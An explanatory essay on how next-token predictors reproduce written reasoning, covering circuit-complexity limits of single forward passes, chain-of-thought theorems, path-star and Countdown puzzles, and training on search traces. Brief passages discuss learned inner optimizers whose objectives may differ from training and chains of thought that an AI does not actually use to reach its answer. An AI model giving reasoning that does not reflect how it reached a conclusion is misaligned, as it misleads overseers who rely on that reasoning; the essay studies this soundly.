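# Predicting written reasoning step by step versus simulating the hidden reasoner

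## Predictors, planners and what gets written down

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text was written by people who were planning something, such as a chess game, a proof, a bridge or a lie. Some of them wrote out their reasoning step by step, while others skipped tedious steps, gave only the conclusion, or offered a reason that was not the real one. When the steps are written down, a model can imitate the planner by predicting one easy step after another, but when they are missing, it will predict better if it works them out internally before predicting the next word. Researchers disagree about how much models do this and whether it would amount to simulating the person who reasoned.

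### Tokens, loss and the forward pass

Models handle text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one, a number or a comma. Given the text so far, a next-token predictor assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training pushes it to give a high probability to the token that comes next. The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two, 1/1024 gives ten, and 1 gives zero. Because the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its loss is the sum of their losses. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1, the sequence has a probability of 1/8 and a loss of three bits.

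This penalty is lowest on average when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Suppose one word follows a certain phrase three times in four, and a different word follows it the rest of the time. A model that gives the more common word a probability of 3/4 has an average penalty of 0.81 bits. With a probability of 1/2, the average is 1 bit. With 99%, it is 1.67 bits, because the penalty is so large when the other word appears. To get below 0.81 bits, a model has to find something in the earlier text that distinguishes the two cases.

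Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, stress the difference between two procedures. In training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, however badly it would have done on its own. This is called teacher-forcing. For example, when the model predicts the eighth word of an expert's sentence, it is given the expert's first seven words. In use, the model draws a token from its own predictions, adds it to the text and predicts again.

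A predictor that works one token at a time can represent planned text, despite the common objection that it cannot. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so every distribution of texts has a next-token predictor that matches it exactly. The chain rule does not establish how much computation that predictor would need or whether training would find it.

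A language model makes each prediction in one forward pass, a single run through the network's layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers, in which each layer takes the output of the layer below and uses an operation called attention to let every position in the text draw on the positions before it. The number of layers does not change with the difficulty of the prediction. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, uses the same 96 layers to predict the word after "once upon a" as it does to predict the last digit of a long product. A longer prompt gives the pass more material to process in parallel, but it does not increase the network's serial depth, the length of the chain of operations that must happen one after another.

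Writing lengthens the chain of dependent operations a model can perform. Each token it produces enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so a result reached at the top layer in one pass, if written down, is available at the start of the next. With L layers and n written tokens, the chain can run through as many as n × L layers, or 4,800 for fifty tokens from a 96-layer network. The written text works as a memory, like the carried digits in multiplication by hand, and Bachmann and Nagarajan cite proofs that transformers can express more when they write intermediate steps first.

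Later passes can draw on the words written so far and, through attention, on internal results from earlier positions. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay on what training rewards, points out that training therefore shapes the computation at one token partly for the benefit of later ones. But these internal results do not extend the chain of computation, because a layer can use only results from lower layers, at its own position or at earlier ones. A calculation left half-finished at a middle layer can continue only in the layers above it until the model writes something down.

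### From predicting a planner to containing one

Text written by planners depends on their planning. A chess player picks a move because of positions that may never arise on the board, and a barrister picks an opening question because of the admission she hopes for an hour later. A predictor that ignores what the writer was looking ahead to must spread its probability over choices the writer had already ruled out, which raises its prediction loss. So a good enough predictor must model the planning. One way to model planning is to do it, so the network may come to contain a planner, meaning something that chooses an action by looking at what would follow from the alternatives.

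The general idea is older than its application to planners. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, quotes a 2023 interview with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already applied the idea to human decisions. It suggests that predicting what people do might require a process similar to human judgment, including internal motives for preferring one option to another. It adds that this could happen even in tasks that seem unrelated to people, as long as people produced the training data.

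The early steps of this argument are solid. If the text depends on the planning, a model that captures the dependence can reach a lower loss. The claim that a model "must" capture it is less certain, because it applies to a predictor that is good enough, and a real model may get most of the available gain from shortcuts. The final step, from modelling a planner to containing one, is even less certain. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, accepts that the training task calls for a model of the thoughts behind the text, but says it would be surprising if the trained network ended up thinking the way humans do.

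The usual definition of a planner inside a network comes from Hubinger and colleagues' account of optimizers. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Planning algorithms qualify because they search through possible plans. A bottle cap keeps water in reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because a person searched for a good design and the cap runs no search. The definition concerns the internal process, so good results alone cannot show that a system meets it.

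Gradient descent, the usual training method, is also an optimizer, since it adjusts the network's parameters little by little to lower the loss. If the trained network itself runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer; a plainer name is "inner optimizer". Its objective may differ from the one used in training. For example, a network that predicts chess games by searching for good moves would score the moves by whether they win, while gradient descent scored only the predictions. The term describes the kind of algorithm the network runs and does not imply that the network contains a small agent. Hubinger and colleagues also concede in their 2019 paper that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer", which makes it hard to check whether a given model contains one.

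Why would gradient descent build a searcher when it could build a large stock of habits? The paper offers a toy model. Let training have P bits of optimizing to spend, where each bit halves the set of candidates still in play. Let there be N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. A network that does x bits of search for itself in each situation costs training f(x) bits to build, and the remainder goes into habits, spread over all the situations. Each situation then gets

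(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Take some invented numbers: P is 1,000, and a searcher worth 5 bits costs 400 to build. With ten situations, habits alone give each of them 100 bits, and the searcher gives 60 + 5 = 65, so habits win. With a thousand situations, habits give 1 bit each and the searcher 5.6. Variety favours search. The authors admit to many questionable simplifications here, the worst for present purposes being that situations share nothing, whereas a habit learned from one chess opening carries over to others. Still, it is hard to think of a training environment more varied than the written record.

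The same authors expect that a penalty on running time, by contrast, would favour heuristics worked out in advance, because search takes time. They add that a system able to store intermediate results and come back to them avoids part of the penalty. Their example was the recurrent network, an older design that carries its state from one step to the next. A language model can store intermediate results in the text it writes.

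None of this follows from the training objective alone. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares training to evolution, which selected people for reproducing but produced brains that do arithmetic without thinking about reproduction. The essay also describes Anthropic's work on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network tracks its place in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating those curves. This mechanism predicts the next token, but it looks nothing like a table of which token tends to follow which, and not much like planning either.

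### Inside one pass or across many tokens

A language model could plan in its internal activations during a forward pass and write down only the result, which researchers call latent planning. Or it could write intermediate steps as text before the answer, as a chain of thought, with each pass contributing one short step. A model can also combine the two, for instance by choosing an approach internally and then writing out the details.

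*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives a small example of the internal kind. Before a model writes "an accountant", it must choose between "a" and "an", and the right choice depends on a word that has not appeared yet. In Qwen-3, a family of open models, the researchers found internal features that represent the coming word. They switched these features off or turned them up to five times their usual strength, and report that the features drive the choice of "an". They also use sentences of the form "there is one dog left" to answer the objection that the model simply treats "an accountant" as a single long word, without planning. In these sentences the verb depends on a number that comes after it, which makes the single-word explanation much less plausible.

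Writing ordinary prose may require little planning beyond the next word or two. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to predict which token a model would write some distance later in continuations of general text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess from word frequencies. Linear probes can miss information that the network stores in a nonlinear form, so this result doesn't prove that the information is absent, but it is evidence against the idea that models routinely carry a detailed draft of the coming sentence.

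A model trained only to predict text needs examples of people writing down their steps to learn to plan in writing. It can learn latent planning from text that gives only the conclusions, because planning helps it predict them, but the whole computation has to fit into the layers of a single forward pass.

### One planner and four records

A small puzzle makes the difference concrete. Someone stands at node 5 of a network of one-way roads and wants to reach node 31. Three paths leave node 5. The first runs through 17 and 8 to 31, another through 2 and 40 to 12, and another through 26 and 9 to 33. The roads come as a shuffled list:

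9→33, 5→2, 17→8, 40→12, 5→26, 8→31, 2→40, 5→17, 26→9. Start: 5. Goal: 31.

This is a path-star graph, which Bachmann and Nagarajan designed as a minimal test of looking ahead. They number the nodes at random for every graph, so remembering an earlier puzzle doesn't help. A planner can solve the puzzle by tracing all three paths outward and keeping the one that ends at 31. Working backward from the goal is quicker, because only one road leads into each node along the way.

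Suppose the planner works backwards, settles on 17, and then leaves one of four records:

- a search trace: "31 is reached from 8, 8 from 17, 17 from 5, so go to 17"
- a tidy route: "17, 8, 31"
- a bare answer: "17"
- an answer with a misleading reason: "17, because it looked pleasant"

The search trace is worked reasoning, text that sets out the intermediate steps before the conclusion they lead to. It is also step-local, meaning that each next token follows from a few earlier ones by a short computation. After "31 is reached from", a predictor must find the one road in the list that ends at 31. After "8 from", it must find the road that ends at 8. When it reaches "so go to", 17 is already written next to the 5. The predictor can thus reproduce the whole search with three lookups, each in its own pass.

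The tidy route contains nearly the same numbers in the opposite order, and the order makes a large difference. Once "17" is on the page, 8 and then 31 are easy to predict, because only one road leads onward at each step. But three roads leave 5, and no road on its own shows whether it is the right one. To predict "17", a model has to take account of 8 and then 31. These are two lookahead steps, meaning later moves that must be considered to get the current choice right. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a later study of the same puzzle, describes the split in similar terms: knowing single edges is enough to predict every node except the leading one, provided that the node before it is correct. A reader would probably call the tidy route a worked solution, but it leaves out the work a predictor needs to choose 17, which is the only step that requires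 any.

When only the answer is written down, the planner becomes a hidden reasoner, because its reasoning determined the one token on the page but does not appear there. A predictor must either trace the path inside a single pass or guess among three neighbours, and guessing gives a higher loss.

The misleading reason leaves that first token as hard to predict as before and adds words that point away from its cause. If the goal changes to 12, the same person writes "2, because it looked pleasant". Over many such records, the goal always predicts the choice, and the stated preference for pleasant nodes doesn't help. To lower its loss on these texts, a model has to learn separately how the person chooses and how the person explains the choice. The graph helps only with the first.

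### Where the hard thinking goes

The fixed depth of a pass suggests that one pass resembles human intuition, which is fast and has room for only so many steps in a row. A chain of thought resembles deliberate thinking, where each idea becomes material for the next. On this view, a model trained on human text does its hard thinking in the text it writes. People write down useful intermediate results, the model learns to do the same, and its later passes use the results it has written. Anyone could then learn how the model solved a difficult problem by reading its solution. In the puzzle, the model that writes the search trace works this way.

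When a hard question with several steps appears in everyday writing, the answer usually follows without the working. A model that replies at once is therefore imitating its training text rather well, even where one pass gives it too little room to get the reply right. The working does follow phrases like "let's take this step by step", so a prompt that contains one steers the model towards writing it out. The answer key to a multiple-choice mathematics test, by contrast, contains only letters, each of which took somebody a few minutes of thought. Training a model to predict those letters rewards it for compressing slow, deliberate work into single passes instead of leaving that work to written steps.

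*Process vs. Product*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, extends the complaint to most of the data that models learn from. The data includes the finished Sherlock Holmes stories but not how Conan Doyle devised the plots, and working code but not the debugging. Schools teach long multiplication by showing children the steps, not just answers such as 3523 × 5573 = 19,633,679. GPT-4 got this multiplication wrong in all ten of the essay's attempts. The essay concludes that finished results are a poor way to teach process, and that models would need training on the steps themselves.

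Yudkowsky draws a different conclusion from the same fact. People craft text over hours or days, and the model has to predict it in a fixed number of serial steps, so the training task is harder than the writer's own and keeps rewarding ability past the human level. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a dialogue between two forum contributors, dxu and habryka reach the corollary that a model might need human-level intelligence internally before its output could mirror what people write. Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with *Process vs. Product*, which is about what training manages to teach. His essay is about what the loss rewards, and a loss can reward a computation that gradient descent never finds.

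## Worked reasoning: reproducing a planner one written step at a time

In the road puzzle, a predictor can reproduce the search trace with three lookups, but to give only the answer it must do the whole search at once. This difference grows with the size of the puzzle. A path of a thousand roads takes a thousand lookups, each no harder than those in the small puzzle, and a network with a fixed number of layers can do them all if it writes down each result before starting the next lookup.

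### What makes a text step-local

The exact definition covers a family of texts about problems of growing size, such as search traces for larger and larger road maps. The family is step-local if, for some fixed numbers k and d, the best prediction of any token depends on at most k earlier tokens and takes a computation at most d operations deep. Larger maps make the traces longer, but k and d stay the same. The k tokens can be anywhere earlier in the text, because attention compares a position with all earlier positions at once, however distant they are.

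The trace for the route from 5 to 31 reads "31 is reached from 8, 8 from 17, 17 from 5, so go to 17". Piece by piece, a predictor needs the following:

| Next words | What they depend on | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | the goal | copy |
| is reached from | the usual wording of such traces | recall |
| 8 | 31 and the road 8→31 | lookup |
| 8 from | the number just written | copy |
| 17 | 8 and the road 17→8 | lookup |
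| 17 from | the number just written | copy |
| 5 | 17 and the road 5→17 | lookup |
| so go to | the 5 just written and the start, also 5 | comparison |
| 17 | the number before the last "from" | copy |

The predictor needs one road from the list for each number that adds new information. It stops after the comparison near the end, which shows that the chain has reached the start.

A transformer can make such a lookup with two attention operations. At the token 31 in "8→31", a low layer stores the number before the arrow. When the trace later reaches "31 is reached from", a higher layer finds the 31 that follows an arrow in the list and copies the stored 8. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that attention can perform this kind of conditional copy when exactly one earlier position meets the condition. The road puzzle satisfies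 this requirement because only one road leads into 31. If two did, the predictor would also have to know how the writer chose between them.

The tidy route "17, 8, 31" is not step-local. If the paths were a hundred nodes long, its first number would depend on about a hundred roads, while each number in the search trace would still depend on only one road.

### The loop does the planning

The planning happens across the loop, in which the predictor writes a token and that token becomes part of the input for the next prediction. No single pass searches for the route. Suppose a different clerk writes each line of the trace, with only the road list and the trace so far to work from. Each clerk finds the road that ends at the last number and writes down where it begins. Together they produce the route, although none of them knows where it leads and the paper only records their steps.

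Working backwards through this puzzle involves no dead ends, so the search is fairly simple. A better example is the game Countdown, in which the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) includes a small instance with the target 10 and the numbers 2, 3 and 5, each to be used once. A depth-first search follows one line of play until it succeeds or fails, then backs up and tries another. Here it begins with 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10. Their sum is 13 and their difference is 7, so both fail. The search backs up and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6 and leads to 11 or 1. It then tries 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5, and adds them to make 10.

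The written trace includes all of this: the current numbers, the operation under trial, its result, the fact that 13 and 10 are unequal, and the point to which the search returns. Most lines require one sum, one comparison or some copying. The loop as a whole is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it goes through candidates and scores each against an explicit target, but a pass that adds 3 and 10 is not an optimizer.

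Some lines are harder to predict. The search ranks the possible operations with a heuristic, or rule of thumb, to decide which to try first, and the ranking depends on all the remaining numbers together. To predict that choice, a network must either rank the options within one pass or find the scores already written in the trace. Search traces can therefore be step-local in most places but harder to predict where the search chooses what to try next.

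The written steps also have to feed into the reasoning that follows. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares chains of thought to thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. It adds that if a system does not reason by means of such chains, any chain that people elicit from it plays no role in the system. A model that found 17 internally and then wrote the trace would produce the same words without having used them to reach 17.

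### What a single pass can compute

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to find out what a forward pass can and cannot compute. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which applies a simple rule such as AND, OR or NOT to ones and zeros. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how long the circuit takes when gates work in parallel. The class TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve when their size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. These circuits may also use threshold gates, which check whether at least a given number of their inputs are ones.

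Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering without written steps, can solve only problems in TC0. Their main assumption is that for an input of n tokens, the numbers inside the network have a precision proportional to log n bits. For a million tokens, log n is about 20. That precision is enough to record a position in the text but far too little to store the whole text in one number.

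The proof replaces the network with a circuit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of such results, describes the usual method, which is to build a small circuit for each part of a layer and then join the circuits. Attention takes weighted averages of many numbers, and threshold gates can do that in constant depth, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed total depth. A longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

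This becomes a limitation only for problems outside TC0. Most theorists believe these include tracking five cards through a long series of shuffles, where the effect of each shuffle depends on the order the last one left, and deciding whether a map of one-way roads contains a route from one place to another. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every instance of either problem in a single pass. But nobody has proved that either problem lies outside TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it remains open whether TC0 is smaller even than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

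Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to transformers computing all positions at once, which is also what makes them practical to train. They speculate that any equally parallel design would have a similar weakness. They also mention that the restriction might help learning by ruling out some wrong solutions, but they have no evidence for this.

A stricter assumption about precision gives a tighter limit. Real networks use 16 or 32 bits whatever the input length, and they round after every addition. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that with constant precision and this kind of rounding, a single pass falls within AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates. Such a network cannot tell in one pass whether a sufficiently long string contains an odd or even number of ones.

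### What written steps add

The limits move once the model can write before it answers, and how far they move depends on how much it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out several cases for an input of n tokens:

- With about log n steps, the model gains little. It can solve at most the problems that a computer with a memory of about log n bits can solve.
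- With about n steps, it can follow any process that has a fixed number of states, such as the card shuffles.
- With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

In their proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the machine's new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. These tokens stand in for the tape, but they list only the changes to it, so before the next step the transformer has to compute which symbol is now under the head. It adds up the recorded moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there and copies the symbol written then.

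These traces are not quite step-local, because the position depends on every earlier move. But attention can add up the moves in one operation, so the depth of each pass doesn't grow with the list. This lets the transformer run a depth-first search on the road maps and decide whether a route exists, using on the order of n² written steps.

In the other direction, an ordinary computer can imitate a transformer that writes t tokens in time roughly proportional to n² + t², so a transformer that writes polynomially many tokens cannot solve problems outside P. The construction that reaches P uses idealised attention heads, each of which spreads its weight evenly over only the best-matching positions. It also needs small changes to the masking and normalisation of standard transformers.

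Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a simpler construction. They list the gates of any circuit so that each gate comes after the gates that feed it. In each pass, attention fetches the values of the next gate's two inputs, a small network computes AND, OR or NOT, and the model writes down the result. A chain of ten thousand gates takes ten thousand written tokens, but each pass computes only one gate. They say that writing down an intermediate result resets its depth to zero. Their construction allows a different set of weights for each input length.

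They also explain why a very short chain adds little. If the model writes ten yes-or-no tokens, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit for an input of 1,024 tokens can be large enough to hold a copy of the model for each chain. It runs all the copies at once and keeps the one whose chain matches what the model would have written. A shallow circuit can therefore still do the job in parallel when an input of n tokens gets about log n steps, but with n steps there are far too many possible chains.

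The written tokens also need to pass on intermediate results. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Wei and others in which a prompt made a model write a row of dots as long as the solution would have been. The dots took up positions in the text but passed on no intermediate results, and the model did no better than when it answered immediately.

Feng and colleagues studied steps closer to those in a textbook. In one task, the model evaluates an arithmetic expression one operation at a time and copies the rest, so (2 + 3) × (7 − 4) becomes 5 × (7 − 4), then 5 × 3, then 15. In another, it solves a set of linear equations by eliminating one variable at a time. To make each number a single token, they used arithmetic modulo a prime, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. They proved that a network with five layers can write out solutions to the arithmetic problems at any length,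 and that four layers are enough for the equations.

A network with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the problem at once unless its width grows faster than any power of the problem's length. This limit depends on the unproved belief that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Feng and colleagues stress that the obstacle is doing the calculation in parallel within so few layers, not the amount of calculation.

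Writing more steps keeps expanding the set of problems a model can solve. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable number of steps r(n) that is at least n, and any power above 1, some problems cannot be solved in r(n) steps but can be solved in r(n) raised to that power. For example, some problems cannot be solved in n² steps but can be solved in n^2.1. The proof relies on a 1960s theorem about running time on Turing machines, so it does not depend on an open conjecture, as the limits on single passes do.

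### From the theorems to a particular network

All these results describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, and none gives the length at which a particular model begins to fail. Merrill and Sabharwal note in their 2022 paper that a practical transformer may easily solve hard problems when the input is small. A network with 96 layers can easily do the three lookups in the road puzzle. Experiments would have to show how far such a network can get without writing, for example on paths of twenty steps. The theorems are also about answering every instance exactly, so a model that gets most maps right would not contradict them.

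The positive results have a different limitation. A construction shows that some setting of the weights would work, but training may never find it, as Merrill and Sabharwal caution in their 2023 paper. The negative results do apply to trained models, because gradient descent cannot find weights that do not exist. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting the formal results with the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

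Li and colleagues began to fill this gap by training small transformers from scratch on four tasks, including combining permutations (the card shuffles) and squaring a number repeatedly modulo a prime. Some networks learned from answers alone and others from written steps. A third group had to produce the intermediate results as they read the question, but never got to read those results back. Written steps might help because they give the network more information about the task, or because writing allows a longer chain of computation. The third group had only the first advantage, while the networks that could use written steps had both, so comparing them helps separate the two explanations.

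On the permutations, networks without written steps mostly stayed near 20%, no better than picking one of five numbers at random, while networks with steps did well. With steps, a single layer was enough for repeated squaring. Extra information without written steps helped most on modular addition, which a shallow circuit can do in parallel. Li and colleagues tested the written steps by giving the network the correct steps so far and checking whether it predicted every next token, so the networks were not working alone from start to finish.

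Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern on arithmetic, equations and two standard programming problems. Networks that answered directly mostly scored below 60%. Networks trained on enough worked examples learned to write complete solutions and could also solve problems longer than those in training. For these tasks at least, gradient descent found something close to what the theorems show is possible.

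### When the facts appear in different texts

Written steps help partly because a model has limited depth. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) proposes another reason, based on how texts group facts together. Wikipedia's page on France names its capital, and the page on Paris describes the city's climate, but a page on a country rarely mentions the climate of its capital. A model that has to describe the climate of France's capital will probably do better if it first writes "the capital of France is Paris", because its training text connects France to Paris, and Paris to its climate, far more often than it connects France directly to that climate.

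This kind of locality concerns which facts appear in the same text, whereas step-locality concerns how much work it takes to predict a token from the ones before it. Prystawski and colleagues represent the world as a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Each training text reports the values of only some of the variables. The texts are local if each covers a neighbourhood in the diagram, meaning a central variable and the others within a few arrows of it.

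They proved a theorem for the simplest case, a chain in which each variable influences the next and the model only ever sees neighbouring pairs. Their idealised model is fitted to the data but also penalised for predictions far from uniform. It therefore predicts a blend of the true probability and a uniform guess for neighbours, and only the uniform guess for variables that never appear together. Under these conditions, going through the variables in between always gives a less biased estimate than predicting directly.

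An invented example shows the size of the effect. Let A, B and C be yes-or-no variables, where B matches A with probability 0.9 and C matches B with probability 0.9. If A is "yes", the true probability that C is "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Suppose the model estimates each link's probability as 90% of the true value plus 10% of 0.5, which gives 0.86. Its direct estimate for C is 0.5, because it has never seen A and C together. If it first predicts B and then C, it gets 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.76. The errors build up over longer chains, and after ten such links the estimate would keep only about a third of the true probability's distance from 0.5.

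Prystawski and colleagues then tested the idea on real transformers. They built ten networks of 100 variables with strong dependencies and trained ten-layer models on a million samples from each. In every network, they chose 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not neighbours and never let the two appear in the same sample. The models then had to predict one member of each pair from the other. A model could predict it directly, or first generate values for the variables in between, for intermediate variables it chose itself, or for irrelevant ones.

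Models trained on local samples predicted clearly more accurately when they worked through the relevant variables than when they predicted directly or worked through irrelevant ones. Models that chose their own steps did about as well as those given the ideal steps. In 70% of cases, the variables they chose accounted for the whole influence of one member of the pair on the other. With this approach, the models came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens of training, while a model trained on nearly complete samples that included the test pairs needed more than three times as much training to predict as well directly.

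The benefit disappeared under other conditions. When each sample contained almost all the variables, intermediate steps made no substantial difference. When the researchers took the neighbourhoods from the wrong network, the variables that appeared together mostly had little influence on each other. The model therefore couldn't reliably connect variables through intermediate steps, and it predicted values from how often they occurred overall. For strongly related pairs that appeared together in local samples, direct prediction was already almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.004 or less.

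The training samples in this study are lists of observations, with no arguments, yet the models produced chains of intermediate values that appeared in no sample. A predictor can therefore do more with written steps than repeat somebody's solution. This was easier than it would be in ordinary prose, because every sample already named one variable after another, so a chain of intermediate values looked like any other sample. Prystawski and colleagues note that richer worlds may need a more expressive language for the steps.

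### Training on written searches

In 2024, two projects trained transformers to imitate complete searches. *Beyond A\**, which introduced a model called Searchformer, used mazes and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks. The searches came from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* ranks the places it could explore next by the distance travelled to reach them plus an estimate of the distance remaining. In the mazes, the estimate counts the horizontal and vertical moves to the goal as if there were no walls. Each training text gave the puzzle, then the record of the A* search, then the best plan.

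Such a record is harder to predict than the backward trace of the road puzzle. To know which place A* explores next, a predictor must find the lowest total among all the places on the list, which gets long in a large maze. A network can make the comparisons in parallel, so the prediction still takes few sequential steps, but it depends on more tokens as the list grows.

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer from scratch on Countdown searches by simple solver programs, written out with all their wrong turns. They compared it with models trained only on the best solution to each problem and found that training on the searches raised accuracy by 25%. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the training data consisted of 500,000 searches, only 57% of which reached a correct solution.

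Step-locality could explain the result. For the target 10, one direct solution is "2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 5 = 10". To predict its first line, a model has to tell the openings that can reach 10 from dead ends such as 2 × 5 and 2 × 3, but the solution, like the tidy route, leaves out the work behind that choice. The full search includes that work, so a model can learn from a search even if it fails. The comparison does not isolate this cause, however, because a model that writes out its search also gets many more passes, and more than one attempt, before it commits to an answer.

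Later work changed the traces themselves. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) takes a search that a model has written, replaces one node with a step from a correct solution, deletes everything after that node, and has the model continue from there.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025), a follow-up, raises doubts about what the traces contribute. It fine-tunes one model on 30-by-30 mazes with only their solutions, and another on 50,000 such mazes with a correct A* trace before each solution. The traces consist of sentences in a fixed form, so a program can check whether a trace is a valid A* search separately from whether the path is right. The paper's subtitle refers to "the unreasonable effectiveness of reasonless intermediate tokens". If a model gives the right path after an invalid trace, it cannot have found that path through the search written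 in the trace.

Li and colleagues mention two studies from 2022 which found that example solutions with incorrect reasoning could still improve a model's answers. But the failure of the dots suggests that extra tokens are not enough by themselves. An improvement from written steps is therefore weak evidence that the model is using them as a search. The evidence is much stronger when a checker confirms the steps and the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

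### An inner planner is unnecessary but still possible

It follows from the lookups that a model can predict a text without an internal planner if the text shows every step. Such texts therefore offer little reward for planning internally. Suppose a network gives each of the three new numbers in the search trace a probability of 99%. Its total loss on them is about 0.04 bits, which is the most that inner search could save. On the bare answer, a network that finds the route instead of guessing among three neighbours saves 1.58 bits.

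A small reward does not rule out an inner planner, though. Gradient descent does not necessarily produce the simplest mechanism that works, and the loss is the same whether the network looks up each road as it goes or computes the whole route before writing the first number. In a puzzle this short, either method fits within the layers of one pass.

Editing the trace could show whether a predictor relies on the written steps or has already found the route itself. Suppose a researcher changes the trace to "31 is reached from 8, 8 from 2, 2 from 5, so go to". A predictor that relies on the written steps will continue with 2, while one that has already found the route may write 17. Accuracy on ordinary traces cannot distinguish the two, because there the written steps agree with the route found internally.

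Longer problems leave less doubt that a network uses its written steps to reach the answer. In experiments by Li and colleagues, shallow networks failed at the permutations when they had to answer without written steps. Similar networks are therefore unlikely to have solved the same problems internally before writing out the steps.

Large language models are a harder case because they have many layers and learn from every kind of record at once. Some training texts include the written search, but others give only the tidy route or the bare answer, and training on those does reward finding 17 before writing it. The model uses the same weights for all of these texts, so if it has learned to search internally to produce bare answers, it may do so even when the steps are written out.

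## What worked reasoning still leaves unwritten

A predictor can follow a search trace using easy lookups because the whole search is in the text. Few human texts are that complete. Even an author who gives every logical step usually leaves out why each step seemed better than the alternatives, which attempts failed, and the order in which the ideas came. Texts therefore differ in how much of the reasoning they show, and a single page can include some of it and omit the rest.

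### One proof, two versions

A limit proof from first-year calculus is a short example. The claim that x² tends to 9 as x tends to 3 means that x² stays as close to 9 as we like, provided x is close enough to 3. In symbols, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x² − 9| < ε whenever 0 < |x − 3| < δ. The person writing the proof has to find a suitable δ for each tolerance ε. Socratic's *How do you prove that the limit of x^2 = 9* (2017), a page on a question-and-answer site, has both the scratch work and the finished proof.

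The scratch work starts from the goal, which is to keep |x² − 9| = |x − 3| × |x + 3| below ε. Choosing δ controls |x − 3| directly, but |x + 3| still varies with x and needs its own bound. If |x − 3| is below 1, then x lies between 2 and 4, so |x + 3| lies between 5 and 7. The product is then at most 7 × |x − 3|, which is below ε as long as |x − 3| is below ε/7. Both conditions have to hold, so δ is the smaller of 1 and ε/7.

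The published version reverses the order. Let ε > 0, and let δ = min(1, ε/7). Suppose 0 < |x − 3| < δ. Then |x − 3| < 1, so 2 < x < 4 and |x + 3| < 7. Also |x − 3| < ε/7, so |x² − 9| = |x − 3| × |x + 3| < (ε/7) × 7 = ε.

A reader can check every line of this, but the 7 appears before the reason for it. In the scratch work, the 7 comes just after the bound x < 4, so a predictor needs only to add 3. In the published version, a predictor that has reached "ε/" has seen only the problem and the 1. It must factor x² − 9, find the upper limit for x and add 3, all in one pass, or else guess. If it gave eight numbers equal probability, its loss on that token would be three bits. If it did the calculation and gave 7 a probability of 99%, the loss would be about 0.01 bits. Either predictor can copy the 7 when it appears again later.

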